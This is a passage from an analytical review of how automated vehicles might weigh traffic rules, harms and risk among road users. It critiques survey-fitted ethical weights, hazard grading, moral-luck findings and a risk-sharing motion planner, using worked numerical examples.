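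Gros, Kester and colleagues (2025), in *Modelling societal preferences for automated vehicle behaviour with ethical goal functions*, estimated the weights. Their earlier participants had rated whether each attribute was relevant, but participants in this study had to give up some of one attribute to get more of another. The team kept the five attributes with the most consistently high relevance ratings and added environmental harm, but still left out character.

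The researchers recruited 89 people on a Dutch university campus, 78% of them students, and excluded two who failed attention checks. Each person answered 24 questions from a set of 30. Each question described in words two things the AV could do, and participants picked one or neither. The researchers fitted one set of weights to critical questions, which involved serious injury or death, and another to the rest.

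To turn choices into weights, they used a multinomial logit model. It adds up the weights of each option to get a utility V, then converts utilities into probabilities:

P(A) = e^V(A) / (e^V(A) + e^V(B) + e^V(neither))

If hardly anyone picks "neither", only the gap between A and B matters. A gap of 0 means a 50% chance of choosing A, a gap of 1 means 73%, and a gap of 2 means 88%. The software searches for the weights that make the participants' actual answers as probable as possible. These are the results, with the levels of each attribute in order:

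| Attribute and levels | Non-critical weights | Critical weights |
|---|---|---|
| Physical harm: none, minor / severe, fatal | 1.09, -0.03 | 0.45, -0.70 |
| Psychological harm: none, low, moderate, severe | 0.02, -0.19, -0.53, -1.99 | moderate -0.99, severe -1.54 |
| Victim's responsibility: full, partial, none, pushed by others | -0.23, -0.34, -0.72, -0.91 | 0, -1.40, -1.89, -1.47 |
| Victim's age: 80+, 50–70, 20–49, child | -0.48, -0.29, -0.63, -0.80 | 0, -0.33, -1.77, -1.30 |
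| AV's breach of the law: none, minor, moderate, severe | 0.02, -0.58, -0.65, -0.99 | 0, -1.71, -1.24, -1.87 |
| Environmental harm: minimal, low, moderate, high | -0.34, -0.32, -0.54, -1.00 | 0, 0.49, -0.41, -0.60 |

Every option has exactly one level of each attribute, so only the differences between weights in the same row are meaningful. The positive weight on severe injury therefore does not mean that participants liked it. In critical choices, a severe injury scores 1.15 higher than a death.

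### What the fitted weights would choose

The paper illustrates the function with a sample question. Both options cause a minor injury and low distress. In the first, someone pushed the victim, who is over 80, into the road. The AV commits a minor infraction and causes major environmental damage. In the second, the victim is aged 20 to 49 and is using a crosswalk properly. The AV commits a severe violation, such as running a red light, and causes minimal environmental damage.

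- First option: -0.03 - 0.19 - 0.91 - 0.48 - 0.58 - 1.00 = -3.19
- Second option: -0.03 - 0.19 - 0.72 - 0.63 - 0.99 - 0.34 = -2.90

The gap is 0.29, so the model gives the second option about a 57% chance of being chosen, ignoring the small constants for the order of the options. Without the environmental harm row, the first option would score higher. Yet 23% of participants said environmental harm should never count in an AV's decisions, a larger share than for any other attribute.

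The critical weights lead to a much worse result. Suppose an AV can obey the law and kill someone, or run a red light and severely injure them instead, with everything else equal. The legal option scores -0.70, and the illegal one scores 0.45 - 1.87 = -1.42. The goal function therefore selects the legal option, which kills the person, and the model predicts that about 67% of people would agree. The result would be the same if the infraction were minor, such as briefly entering a bus lane.

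Participants probably did not want this. All of them said that physical harm should always count, while only 13% said the same of legality. The function first picks any option from a lower harm group and uses the weights only to break ties, but this safeguard does nothing here because severe injury and death belong to the same group. Gros and colleagues based the priority for lower harm groups on what people did in a pilot, and the experiment could not test it because no question mixed the two groups.

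### How good 63.8% is

The team tested the model five times, each time fitting it to four fifths of the answers and predicting the rest. It correctly predicted 63.8% of the choices between the two options on average, with individual rounds ranging from 57.5% to 66.6%. Guessing would get 50%, because the team left out answers in which people picked neither.

The model appears to do better on a second measure of fit, but much of that apparent success comes from predicting that people would rarely pick "neither". The measure is 0 for a model that does no better than guessing and 1 for a perfect one, and it came to 0.43 for critical choices and 0.46 for the others. These figures match a calculation whose baseline gives all three answers an equal chance, even though people picked "neither" only 3.4% of the time. Using that percentage in the baseline, and splitting the rest evenly between the other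 two answers, would lower the figure for all the data to about 0.26.

No single goal function could match 100% of participants' answers, because participants disagreed and the function gives everyone the same answer to a question. At best, it matches the majority every time. The team measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and got 0.29. If the two options were about equally popular overall, the majority answer made up between 65% and 77% of responses on average. By this rough calculation, the model achieved at least half of the possible improvement over guessing, and perhaps nearly all of it.

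People may also answer the same question differently at different times, as some participants admitted they might. The questionnaire repeated at least one choice, but the paper does not report how often the answers matched, which would have been the most useful comparison. If people gave the same answer 80% of the time, for example, a perfect model of each individual could predict about 89% of their answers, and most of the shortfall would come from differences between people.

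The paper reports that participants switched between the first and second option 55.8% of the time from one question to the next, and treats this as a sign of engagement. Someone answering at random would switch about half the time, so this rate does not show that the answers were consistent.

The test was also fairly easy. The sizes of the five groups suggest that the team split up individual answers rather than questions. If so, the model had been trained on other people's answers to every question in the test, whereas an AV will encounter situations that nobody has judged. The 63.8% also comes from a simplified model with about 14 weights for each kind of choice, while the weights in the table come from the fuller version.

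*ScenicRules* (2026) checked a ranked rulebook against people's preferences between driving paths in 92 scenarios. The two disagreed about 20% of the time. The median individual matched the group's preference about 84% of the time, so the rulebook agreed with people nearly as often as a typical person did. This does not show that rulebooks beat weighted sums, because the benchmark's designers had tuned the rules to maximise agreement, and comparing two ways of driving past an obstacle may be easier than comparing a child's trauma with a pensioner's death.

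### Averaging people who disagree

An average can hide clear preferences. Suppose half of the public would always have the AV cross the line to give a cyclist room, and the other half would never allow it. The average weight on the line would be near zero even though people care about it, and the model would predict a 50% chance of crossing.

Gros and colleagues regard the disagreement as genuine and describe their function as the central tendency of the people they asked. They suggest looking for groups with similar views and giving each its own function, or estimating how widely the weights vary. Either approach would describe the public better, but the designer still wouldn't know which function to install, because a car's function also affects the cyclists around it, whatever their own views.

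Forced choices also don't record how strongly people feel. If 55 people slightly prefer a close pass and 45 find it outrageous, the close pass wins. Ratings keep some of that information, but one person's 3 may mean the same as another's 5. A designer could separately ask people which options are unacceptable and use the answers to set limits before adding up votes or ratings. That would protect a large minority from a narrow majority, but it would also make it more likely that every option is ruled out.

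The choice of participants also matters. Only 8% of these participants mainly travelled by car, while 36% mainly cycled, so their views on passing a cyclist might differ a good deal from those of commuters in Texas. Gros and colleagues accept that other countries would need their own experiments, but the same problem arises between drivers and cyclists in one city.

### Inputs that occur together

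If every dangerous pass in an experiment is also illegal, the answers can be used to estimate only the combined weight of danger and illegality. A weight of 3 for danger and 1 for illegality would fit the answers exactly as well as 1 for danger and 3 for illegality. But an AV would give a dangerous, legal pass a penalty of 3 under the first set of weights and 1 under the second.

The Dutch experiment had a severe form of this problem. Its 12 critical questions gave the model only 12 splits between the two options to fit, but describing the differences between the levels of all six attributes takes 14 weights. The few people who picked "neither" supply the missing information, which is a weak basis for deciding how much a death matters. This may be why, under the critical weights, a death scores better than a bus-lane infraction and a minor infraction scores worse than a moderate one.

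Gros and colleagues found correlations above 0.8 in absolute value between 13 pairs of estimated weights in the critical model and 30 pairs in the other model. They treated this as an estimation problem and removed or merged several weights. Elsewhere in the paper, they interpret the same correlations as evidence that people see moral links between, for instance, severe trauma and a victim's responsibility. The first interpretation is safer, because correlations between estimated weights mostly show which weights cannot be distinguished with the data.

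More questions, with combinations chosen to separate the attributes, would help, but the need for realism limits how far researchers can separate them. People in the pilot found it incoherent that someone could die without any psychological harm, so the team tied severe physical harm to at least moderate distress.

Overlap also makes it harder to remove an input that the law forbids. A German AV could not use the weights on age to choose between victims. If a developer deleted age and refitted the model, the weights on attributes that tended to occur with young victims could capture part of age's effect. The developer would need to check that cases differing only in these attributes still receive defensible scores.

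### Weights that change with the scene

Even well-measured weights may apply only to the scenes in which they were measured. In *Morality on the road*, the difference in character's effect between the school run and the cat story accounted for about 13% of the variation in ratings, by the paper's measure, compared with about 5% for character's overall effect. A designer who learned the weight from one story would have badly misjudged character's effect in the other, although the cat story's poor fit probably exaggerates the contrast.

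In real driving, the weights also change with speed. Sarkar and colleagues found significant differences between speeds in 72% of their comparisons of fitted weights, against 42% for fitted safety thresholds. Where there was a difference, faster drivers gave safety less weight. An AV that copied this pattern would give safety less weight the faster it went. The thresholds differed less often, which is a modest argument for using safety limits instead of weights. In *ScenicRules*, priority orders made for particular scenarios also matched people better than one order for all of them.

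A designer can use different weights for each kind of scene, but the AV then has to recognise which kind it is in, and its behaviour may change abruptly at the boundary between them. It is often better to add an input for the fact that explains why people judge the scenes differently. If people accept crossing a solid line around a stalled lorry but not around a slow cyclist, the planner could represent how long the obstruction will last and keep one weight for the line. This works only when the designer can identify that fact.

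### Choosing the weights openly

A designer can start from the preferences of a stakeholder, such as a government, a manufacturer or a passenger, instead of inferring the weights from a crowd. Caballero, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2022) take this approach in *Modeling Ethical and Operational Preferences in Automated Driving Systems*. They set out a tree of objectives for an AV, suggest how to measure each one, and provide utility functions that combine the measures. The stakeholder can adapt all of these to its own ethical view, then test them in a simulation to see the trade-offs.

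A city could use this method to raise the weight on risk to cyclists, see how much longer the queues become, and decide whether to accept the result. The Dutch participants, by contrast, answered one question at a time and never saw the function that their answers produced. If someone had shown them that it rated a death as preferable to a trip through a bus lane, they could have objected.

The method does not specify which stakeholder should decide. *Managing driving modes in automated driving systems* (2021), a related paper, notes that a utility function can aim at everyone's welfare or at the driver's survival, and says universal agreement on an AV's morality is unlikely. A company that sells cars to drivers has a reason to prefer the driver's survival. If the weights are stated openly, a regulator can at least see that preference and forbid it.

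The two approaches work better together. A city can use experiments to find where its weights differ from residents' choices, and it can reject fitted weights that produce indefensible results. Before a planner uses either set of weights, someone should test it on cases with uncontroversial answers, such as weighing a parked car against a certain crash, or a bus-lane infraction against a death.

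## Grading the hazard of a situation

If people weigh rules and outcomes differently when a situation is dangerous, an AV has to measure the danger before it can select the weights. Psychologists and engineers measure danger in quite different ways.

### Stakes, severity and control

The psychologists class a situation as low or high stakes by whether a life is threatened. This division is useful for designing experiments, but it depends on what could happen in a story and takes little account of how probable that is. Almost any manoeuvre near a cyclist could kill someone, so on a strict reading nearly all driving is high-stakes.

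Under ISO 26262, the international safety standard for electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, engineers grade the danger of a possible malfunction on three scales. They grade the severity of the harm from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal). They grade exposure, meaning how often the vehicle is in a situation where the fault would be dangerous, from E0 to E4. They grade controllability, meaning how easily the driver or other people could still avoid the harm, from C0 to C3. The three grades together determine how strict the safety requirements are. The worst grade on all three scales leads to level D, the strictest, and an improvement of one grade on any scale lowers the level to C.

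The psychologists' scheme has no counterpart to controllability, which changes when there is no driver. A driver may be able to brake when a steering aid fails, but a passenger in the back of an AV cannot, and a cyclist between the AV and the kerb has little room to escape.

Engineers apply ISO 26262 to faults while designing a vehicle. It was not meant for a planner choosing a path, which can pass a cyclist too closely even when it works exactly as intended. The factors the standard uses to grade hazards are still useful on the road, provided the vehicle can estimate them in a fraction of a second.

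### One pass at two speeds

The risk of a harm is its probability multiplied by its severity, and when a manoeuvre could cause several harms, the planner adds up their risks. Noah Goodall's *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* gives an example from a Google patent. An AV is waiting behind a large truck that hides the traffic light, and could move into the left lane for a better view. Being hit from behind has a severity of 10,000 and a probability of 0.03%, so its risk is 3. Hitting a pedestrian who runs out has a severity of 100,000 and a probability of 0.001%, so its risk is 1. A 10% chance of losing some useful camera information also has a risk of 1.

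The four crash risks in the patent total 6.5, but if the AV's route turns right at the light, moving left adds 50 for interfering with the turn. Goodall stresses that the magnitudes are only examples, but a vehicle that used them would stay out of the left lane mainly to protect its route.

The same method works for passing a cyclist. The probabilities below are invented, but they follow the engineers' habit of treating control separately.

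| | Pass at 30 km/h | Pass at 60 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclist swerves into the AV's path | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| AV then fails to avoid the cyclist | 2% | 8% |
| Impact kills the cyclist | 5% | 40% |
| Risk of death per pass | 1 in 100 million | 32 in 100 million |

Doubling the speed makes the pass 32 times as dangerous, because the AV is less able to avoid the cyclist and a collision is far more likely to kill. A psychologist would probably give the slow and fast passes the same label.

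Whether either risk is acceptable depends partly on what the AV gains. Goodall cites US Department of Transportation guidance from 2015, which valued preventing a death at $9.4 million and an hour of a traveller's time at $13.30. At those values, saving a minute is worth about 22 cents, which justifies a risk of death of up to roughly 2.4 in 100 million. The slow pass is within that limit, but the fast one is 13 times over it. A full calculation would also include injuries, which are much more common than deaths and might rule out the slow pass too.

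Multiplying probability by severity loses information. A graze that is certain to happen and a remote chance of death can have the same calculated risk, and people may feel very differently about them. A planner should therefore keep probability and severity as separate values, even if it also uses their product.

### Small risks across a fleet

A passenger could reasonably ignore a risk of 32 in 100 million. The company that runs the vehicle can't, because its fleet repeats the manoeuvre:

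expected deaths = number of passes × risk of death per pass

If the fleet passes 100 million cyclists a year, the expected number of deaths is 1 at the lower speed and 32 at the higher one. Even at the lower speed, the chance of at least one death that year is 63%. Goodall notes more generally that once software fixes a vehicle's position in the lane or its distance from pedestrians, any imbalance in crash risk turns into actual crashes.

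This makes the stakes harder to state. Someone watching a single pass will probably think about the driver's patience and the painted line, but the engineer who sets the passing speed for the fleet is deciding whether about 31 more people die each year. If that engineer bases the weights on judgments of single passes, those deaths may count for very little in the decision.

Researchers could test this by describing the same setting to one group as a single pass and to another as a year of passes. If the answers differed, the yearly version would seem the better guide to a fleet setting, because it describes the effects of the engineer's choice. But people given the yearly version may focus so much on the number of deaths that they forget the millions of hours spent waiting behind bicycles.

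### A medical scare and a hijacking

The main evidence on how stakes affect the three ADC inputs comes from the 2018 experiments by Dubljević and colleagues. They analysed ratings from 1,311 people recruited online, after 152 members of philosophy networks had completed a pretest.

In the low-stakes story, a husband may have syphilis. Depending on the version, he has been loyal or unfaithful, he tells his wife the truth or lies, and either it is a false alarm or they are both ill. In the high-stakes story, an armed jewel thief hijacks a small plane. One passenger, a martial arts instructor, wants either to protect the others or to keep the jewels. He calms the thief or cripples him with a blow to the neck, and the pilot and four passengers either survive or die.

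In the first experiment, 525 people each rated all eight versions of the medical story. In the second, 786 people each rated only one version of each story, so they could not tell which details the researchers were changing. The table shows how many points each good input added on the scale from 1 to 10.

| Input | Medical story, first experiment | Medical story, second experiment | Hijacking, second experiment |
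|---|---|---|---|
| Good character | 1.86 | 2.05 | 0.50 |
| Good deed | 4.44 | 4.17 | 1.46 |
| Good outcome | 0.55 | 1.21 | 2.93 |

In the second experiment, the deed counted more than three times as much as the outcome in the medical story, but the outcome counted twice as much as the deed in the plane story. A planner with one fixed set of weights could not reproduce both patterns.

The deed still mattered in the plane scenario, although Dubljević and colleagues had suggested it might become irrelevant once the consequences were serious enough. When the instructor was greedy, calming the thief instead of crippling him added about 2.4 points if everyone died and 1.0 if everyone survived. This is a reason to be cautious about planners such as Geisslinger's, which count only risk once no acceptable path remains.

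But the stories differ in much more than their stakes. Crippling an armed hijacker is easier to defend than lying to one's wife. Even when a greedy instructor crippled the hijacker and everyone died, the average rating was 4.1, about the same as for the loyal husband who lied about a false alarm. The deed may have counted for less on the plane because it was less clearly wrong.

The outcomes also changed in size, from two curable infections to five deaths, so a larger effect of outcome does not show that people gave more weight to each unit of harm. The medical story involves some danger too, since it describes syphilis as potentially life-threatening. Dubljević and colleagues accept that the particular stories, rather than the stakes, may have changed how the inputs interacted.

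The weight given to outcome can change even when the stakes stay the same. Cecchini and colleagues surveyed ethicists about the same minor accidents in text and in video, and the effect of a good outcome differed slightly more between the two media than it did here between the medical story and the hijacking.

A better-controlled experiment would keep one story and change only the danger. A driver could cross the same line for the same reason at 30 or 60 km/h, with an oncoming lorry 400 or 100 metres away. The ratings would then show whether people give less weight to the crossing itself as the danger grows.

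### Why severe harm had its own questions

Gros and colleagues never asked anyone in their choice experiment to choose between a minor injury and a death. They expected people to avoid the severe harm regardless of the other factors, so the answers would have revealed almost nothing about legality, responsibility or the environment.

The logit model they used shows why. If avoiding a death gave one option an advantage of 7 points, about 99.9% of people would choose it. If that option also involved breaking the law, and this reduced its advantage by 1 point, the share would fall to 99.8%. With only 87 participants, the researchers would expect fewer than one person to choose the other option in either case, so they could not detect the effect of breaking the law.

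This was a sensible way to measure the smaller weights. But it solves a problem in the experiment, and doesn't show that people have different moralities for dangerous and safe situations.

The relevance ratings that Gros and colleagues collected for their earlier methodology paper are the better evidence for a shift. On a scale from 1 to 5, the rated relevance of physical harm rose from 3.91 in non-critical scenes to 4.61 in critical ones, and that of psychological harm rose from 2.81 to 3.69. The rating for the AV's obedience to the law fell from 3.07 to 2.42, and the rating for damage to the car fell the most, from 3.80 to 2.01.

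The choice experiment points the other way on legality. The gap between full compliance and a severe violation was 1.01 in non-critical choices and 1.87 in critical ones. These figures are not directly comparable, because all the weights in a logit model grow when people answer more consistently. Dividing each by the gap between the two levels of physical harm in the same model removes that problem:

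- Non-critical: 1.01 / 1.12 = 0.90
- Critical: 1.87 / 1.15 = 1.63

By this measure, legality mattered more when lives were at risk, although Gros and colleagues describe the opposite pattern. The critical weights are based on little data, so the ratings are probably more reliable for the direction of the change. The ratings don't show the size of the change, because raters didn't have to give anything up.

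The two papers also distinguish critical from non-critical situations differently. In the ratings study, a scene was critical if harm was highly probable, though participants could decide for themselves what "critical" meant. The choice experiment sorted its questions by severity. A one-in-a-million chance of death is non-critical by probability but critical by severity, as is much ordinary driving.

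This ambiguity could be disastrous for a vehicle, because the ethical goal function compares harm groups before it applies weights. Suppose one path has a one-in-a-million chance of killing someone and another is certain to bruise someone. If any chance of death puts a path in the severe group, the AV chooses the bruise, and a fleet would bruise about a million people for each life it saved. If the AV instead groups paths by their most probable outcome, it ignores the chance of death, even when that chance is 40%.

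Some participants asked for information about uncertainty. Gros and colleagues reply that an AV would account for uncertainty when estimating the attributes. That is reasonable, but the function still needs a rule for a death that is only 1% likely, and the experiment did not measure such a rule.

### A switch or a gradual change

Gros and colleagues acknowledge that classifying situations in real time is difficult. They suggest treating high speeds, vulnerable road users or imminent collisions as signs of a critical situation. Cyclists are vulnerable road users, so that sign alone would make much of city driving critical. They also note that braking can make a critical situation non-critical as it unfolds. Misclassification near the boundary, they add, could make the vehicle's behaviour ethically inconsistent.

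An invented example shows how large the inconsistency could be. An AV can either follow a traffic rule and accept some danger, or break the rule and avoid the danger. At low hazard, the rule has a weight of 4 and the danger a weight of 1. At high hazard, the weights are 1.5 and 3, roughly as in the hijacking. One planner switches from the low-hazard weights to the high-hazard weights when the estimated chance of a serious collision reaches 1%. Another changes the weights linearly as the estimated chance rises from 0.5% to 1.5%. The table shows the rule's weight minus the danger's weight, so the AV follows the rule when the number is positive.

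| Estimated hazard | Switch at 1% | Gradual change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 0.9% | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| 1.1% | -1.5 | 0.3 |
| 1.5% | -1.5 | -1.5 |

Between danger levels of 0.9% and 1.1%, the switch moves the balance by 4.5 points, while the gradual change moves it by 0.9 points. An AV is unlikely to estimate danger precisely enough to tell those two levels apart. With the switch, the AV might start to cross a line, return to its lane and start crossing again as its estimate fluctuated.

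The gradual planner also changes its choice at some point, here at about 1.17%, because it has to follow one path or the other. But near that point it gives the two paths almost equal scores, so a small error makes its choice only slightly worse by its own standard.

A switch has practical advantages, though. A regulator can state the rule in one sentence and test the vehicle on either side of the threshold. Engineers can also make the AV switch back and forth less often by using two thresholds, so that it adopts the high-hazard weights at 1.2% and drops them only at 0.8%. But two AVs facing the same 1% hazard may then act differently because one faced a higher hazard a few seconds earlier, which would be hard to explain to an injured cyclist.

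Averaging over uncertainty about the hazard makes even a switch at 1% gradual. Suppose the AV assigns equal probability to a true hazard of 0.6% and one of 1.4%. The switch gives 3 at 0.6% and -1.5 at 1.4%, so the average is 0.75 in favour of the rule. As the evidence of danger grows stronger, this average falls smoothly, with no jump at 1%.

The weights may not need to change for safety to outweigh legality as the risk of death rises. Suppose an AV loses 2 points for breaking a rule and 10 million for a death. Removing a 1 in 10 million risk of death gains 1 point, so the AV keeps the rule. Removing a 1 in 1 million risk gains 10 points, so it breaks the rule.

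If the weight on harm also rises with the hazard, the danger is counted twice, once in the risk estimate and again in the weight. A risk ten times as high, given three times the weight, produces a penalty 30 times as large. Goodall would accept something like this, since he argues that the value placed on a life should rise steeply as death becomes more likely, partly because people do not use the official value of a statistical life when deciding whether to rescue trapped miners. This is a respectable moral position, but it needs a separate justification. Fixed weights on carefully estimated risk seem the better starting point unless people's judgments clearly show that the weights should rise with the hazard.

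### Choices made before anyone knows the outcome

Krügel and Uhl (2022), in *Autonomous vehicles and moral judgments under risk*, looked for such a change in three studies with 1,011 US residents. *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, Krügel's doctoral thesis (2024), also reports the results.

The study began with the standard trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it towards one. Of the participants, 92% thought the single person should be sacrificed. This fell to 91% when the five had a 1% chance of escaping, then gradually to 49% as their chance rose to 20%, 50% and 80%. An even split makes sense at 80%, because five people with a 20% risk of death and one person facing certain death both amount to one expected death.

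In the last study, an empty self-driving car approached a narrow stretch of road and had to endanger either five road workers or one. The chance of an accident was always 1% for the single worker and ranged from 1% down to 0.2% for the group. The answers were almost identical to those about the trolley, even though the probabilities were about a hundred times smaller.

People therefore seemed to respond to how the two risks compared, not to how high both were. This counts against changing an AV's weights merely because harm has become more probable. It doesn't settle whether weights should change with severity, and the study involved no traffic rule. Participants may also have found it easier to compare 1% with 0.2% than to consider how small both figures are.

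In a later German survey, which Krügel also describes, 1,807 people used a slider to position an AV between two other road users. The middle position made a collision least likely, but on average participants moved the AV towards the vehicle with fewer people in it. Krügel and Uhl report very similar preferences among almost 11,000 people in eight countries in *The global consensus on the risk management of autonomous driving*. A planner that graded hazard only by the chance of a collision would leave out the number of people at risk, which most of these people care about.

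In *How Should Autonomous Cars Drive?*, Meder, Fleischhut and colleagues (2019) gave participants the more familiar option of braking. A pedestrian appeared in front of an AV, which could make an emergency stop in its lane or swerve towards a bystander on the pavement. The chance of hitting the pedestrian was 20%, 50% or 80%. The chance of hitting the bystander was 50% in some cases, and in others the car could not estimate it.

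According to *To crash or swerve?* (2018), a release from the Society for Risk Analysis, more than 85% of the 872 participants preferred to stay in the lane, and about 70% did so when the bystander's risk was unknown. Nobody wanted to swerve when the pedestrian's risk was 20% and the bystander's was 50%, and people still considered staying more acceptable when both risks were 50%.

Somewhat surprisingly, an unknown risk made people more willing to swerve. They may have assumed that a pavement is usually clear enough to get past someone. Whatever the reason, a planner that treated every unknown probability as 50% would not match their judgment.

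Meder and colleagues conclude that people regard staying in the lane as a reasonable default, even when it does not minimise the expected loss. According to the release, this may be because an emergency stop follows the normal rules of driving and keeps the car easier to control. If so, people may share the engineers' concern with controllability. A swerving car can skid, or hit someone its sensors have not yet detected. Participants who had such dangers in mind may have been accounting for a risk that the experiment left out, rather than putting a rule ahead of safety.

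### Moral luck

Most people blame a careless driver who hits a child more than an equally careless one who doesn't, although neither driver could control that difference. Philosophers call this moral luck, a term Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel made familiar in the 1970s.

Meder and colleagues measured the effect of luck in a second experiment, with 766 people. When the AV had stayed in its lane, people judged it the same whether or not it had hit anyone. When it had swerved, about 40% preferred swerving if nobody was hit, but fewer than 20% did if somebody was. A developer who wants to avoid public anger therefore has a reason to program emergency stops even where swerving would be safer, because a stop will be easier to defend if somebody is hit.

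Judging a pass by its outcome can be reasonable, because a crash is evidence about how the vehicle was driven. Suppose an observer thinks a pass was equally likely to be careful, with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a crash, or reckless, with a 1 in 100 chance. If there is a crash, the odds that the pass was reckless become 100 to 1. But once the observer knows the risk, a crash adds no evidence about it, and any extra blame is for luck. Responses to vignettes that don't state the risk mix blame for inferred recklessness with blame for luck.

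According to *Inferences about moral character moderate the impact of consequences*, how much a lucky or unlucky outcome changes blame and praise depends on what people infer about the character of the person responsible. An outcome effect measured with abusive and loving parents may therefore be too large or too small for an AV, which has little or no character to judge.

Converting ratings of known outcomes into weights on risk can give absurd results, even when the ratings come from a high-stakes story. On the plane, a good deed was worth 1.46 points and saving five people was worth 2.93. If a planner applied those weights to a traffic rule and multiplied the outcome by its probability, it would break the rule only when:

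reduction in the chance of five deaths × 2.93 > 1.46

Crossing a solid line would have to reduce the chance of killing five people by about 50 percentage points, so an AV could stay on its side even if crossing would remove a 40% chance of killing them. Surely none of the participants wanted that. They were rating the instructor's conduct on a ten-point scale, which cannot show five deaths as thousands of times as bad as a minor breach.

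Ratings of known outcomes are still useful for predicting whom the public will blame. AVs could also make the influence of luck easier to study after real crashes, if their logs preserve the planner's risk estimate from before the crash. Investigators could show that record to two groups, telling only one of them the outcome, and the difference between the groups' verdicts would measure how much of the blame was for bad luck.

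## Choosing a path and sharing risk among road users

Even with good weights and a good estimate of the hazard, an AV has to pick one path, and almost any path puts some people in more danger than others. The planner that Geisslinger and colleagues published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2023 makes this division of risk explicit. Geisslinger's doctoral thesis, *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), describes the planner in more detail and tests more versions of it.

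### From candidate paths to a risk for each person

Ten times a second, the planner generates candidate paths, sorts them by validity, calculates a cost for each path in the best available class, and picks the one with the lowest cost. It generates the candidates by varying the AV's position across the road and its speed two seconds ahead. Five positions and five speeds, for example, would give 25 paths. Looking further ahead took more computing time without improving the planning much.

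The planner then estimates a risk (probability times harm) for each person on each path. Its neural network uses a map and up to two seconds of others' past movement to predict where they will go. The probability of a collision at any moment is roughly the share of the predicted positions that would overlap with the AV.

The estimate of harm starts with how sharply a collision would change each party's speed. For road user A, hit by B, the change is:

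Δv_A = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 v_A v_B cos α)

Here m is mass, v is speed and α is the angle between the two directions of travel. Suppose a 1,500 kg car at 50 km/h runs into the back of a cyclist doing 18 km/h, who weighs 90 kg with the bicycle. The cyclist's speed changes by about 30 km/h and the car's by less than 2 km/h. A curve that the team fitted to US crash records turns this change into a harm between 0 and 1:

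H = 1 / (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁Δv − c_area))

The constants differ between protected people, such as car occupants, and unprotected ones, such as cyclists. For car occupants, they also depend on which part of the car takes the impact.

H is the probability of a serious injury or worse, so the planner treats a death and a badly broken leg alike. Geisslinger and colleagues chose this definition to avoid ranking death against lifelong disability. It keeps the model simple, but two crashes with the same H may differ considerably in how likely they are to be fatal.

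A person's risk on a path is the highest value of probability times harm at any moment. Adding the values from all moments would count the same possible collision many times.

### The five principles as formulas

Four of the principles are costs. With n people whose risks are R₁ to Rₙ, they are:

- Least total risk: J_B = (R₁ + … + Rₙ) / n
- Equality: J_E = the average difference in risk across all pairs of people
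- Protection of the worst-off: J_M = (greatest harm to anyone)^γ, with γ at least 1
- Responsibility: J_R = r₁R₁ + … + rₙRₙ, with each r from 0 to just under 1

The planner combines them as follows:

J_risk = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M − (w_B / n) J_R

The minus sign reduces the weight given to the risk of people responsible for the danger. If someone has an r of 0.5, their risk counts half as much in the total. People can be responsible because they broke a traffic rule, because they drive a heavy vehicle, or because they had room to avoid the collision, as a driver who runs into the car in front usually did.

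The fifth principle, the maximum acceptable risk, is the hard limit discussed earlier. Before calculating any costs, the planner discards every path that would put someone's risk above it, unless every path would.

Geisslinger argues for combining the principles because each gives strange answers by itself. Equality alone, for example, would favor a path certain to cause two people the greatest possible harm over one with a 10% chance of slight harm to one of them and no risk to the other.

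### Three people and three different choices

Suppose an AV comes round a bend on a road with a solid centre line. A cyclist is close ahead and a car is approaching in the other lane. The AV can brake hard, squeeze past the cyclist, or cross the line. Each cell in this invented example shows probability × harm = risk, with one combined figure per person for simplicity.

| Path | AV passenger | Cyclist | Oncoming driver | Total risk |
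|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 10% × 0.02 = 0.002 | 10% × 0.30 = 0.030 | 0 | 0.032 |
| Squeeze past | 2% × 0.05 = 0.001 | 2% × 0.80 = 0.016 | 0 | 0.017 |
| Cross the line | 2% × 0.50 = 0.010 | 0.5% × 0.80 = 0.004 | 2% × 0.50 = 0.010 | 0.024 |

Squeezing past has the lowest total risk. Crossing the line spreads risk most equally, with a gap of only 0.006 between the highest and lowest risk. Braking best protects the worst-off, because its greatest harm is 0.30, compared with 0.80 for the other options.

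Under the mixture, the AV could take any of the three actions, and the exponent γ matters as much here as the weights. With γ at 25 and equal weights, the AV crosses the line (a cost of 0.0053, against 0.0067 for squeezing past and 0.0102 for braking). With the weights that Geisslinger later took from a survey, 0.53 for total risk, 0.12 for equality and 0.35 for the worst-off, it squeezes past (0.0056, against 0.0060 and 0.0081). With γ at 10, it brakes under either set of weights, because 0.8¹⁰ is about 0.11, far larger than any risk in the table.

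Responsibility can also change the choice of path. If the oncoming driver is speeding and has an r of 0.8, their risk counts as 0.002, and the total for crossing falls from 0.024 to 0.016, which is now the lowest. The AV's passenger, who has done nothing wrong, then bears ten times as much risk as they would if the AV squeezed past.

Setting the limit too low can expose someone to more risk. If nobody may face a risk above 0.012, crossing the line is the only valid path. If the limit is 0.009, no path is valid, so the planner goes back to comparing them all. With the survey weights and γ at 25, it then squeezes past the cyclist, who faces a risk of 0.016. A designer could avoid this by having the planner pick the path that exceeds the limit by the least when none is valid.

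The equality term has a worse flaw, which philosophers call levelling down. Suppose the AV could cross the line in two ways that differ only in the cyclist's risk, which is 0.004 in one and 0.007 in the other. The second benefits nobody, but it raises J_B by 0.001 and lowers J_E by 0.002, so with equal weights the planner chooses it. By these formulas, the planner can raise the safest person's risk for nobody's benefit whenever the weight on equality is more than half the weight on total risk, as it was in the 2023 article's tests.

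The survey weights prevent levelling down unless the safest person has an r above about 0.55. Geisslinger and colleagues write that their design is never intended to raise a responsible person's risk without any benefit. This is true of the total-risk and responsibility terms together, but not of the whole formula.

### Asking people how to share the risk

The online survey had nine questions. Each showed the collision probability and harm that each of two people would face under two options, and participants picked the fairer option. They judged as outsiders who didn't know which person they might be, an idea Geisslinger took from the philosopher John Rawls. Geisslinger excluded people who had clicked through too fast, which left 247 participants, about 80% of them men and most of them German.

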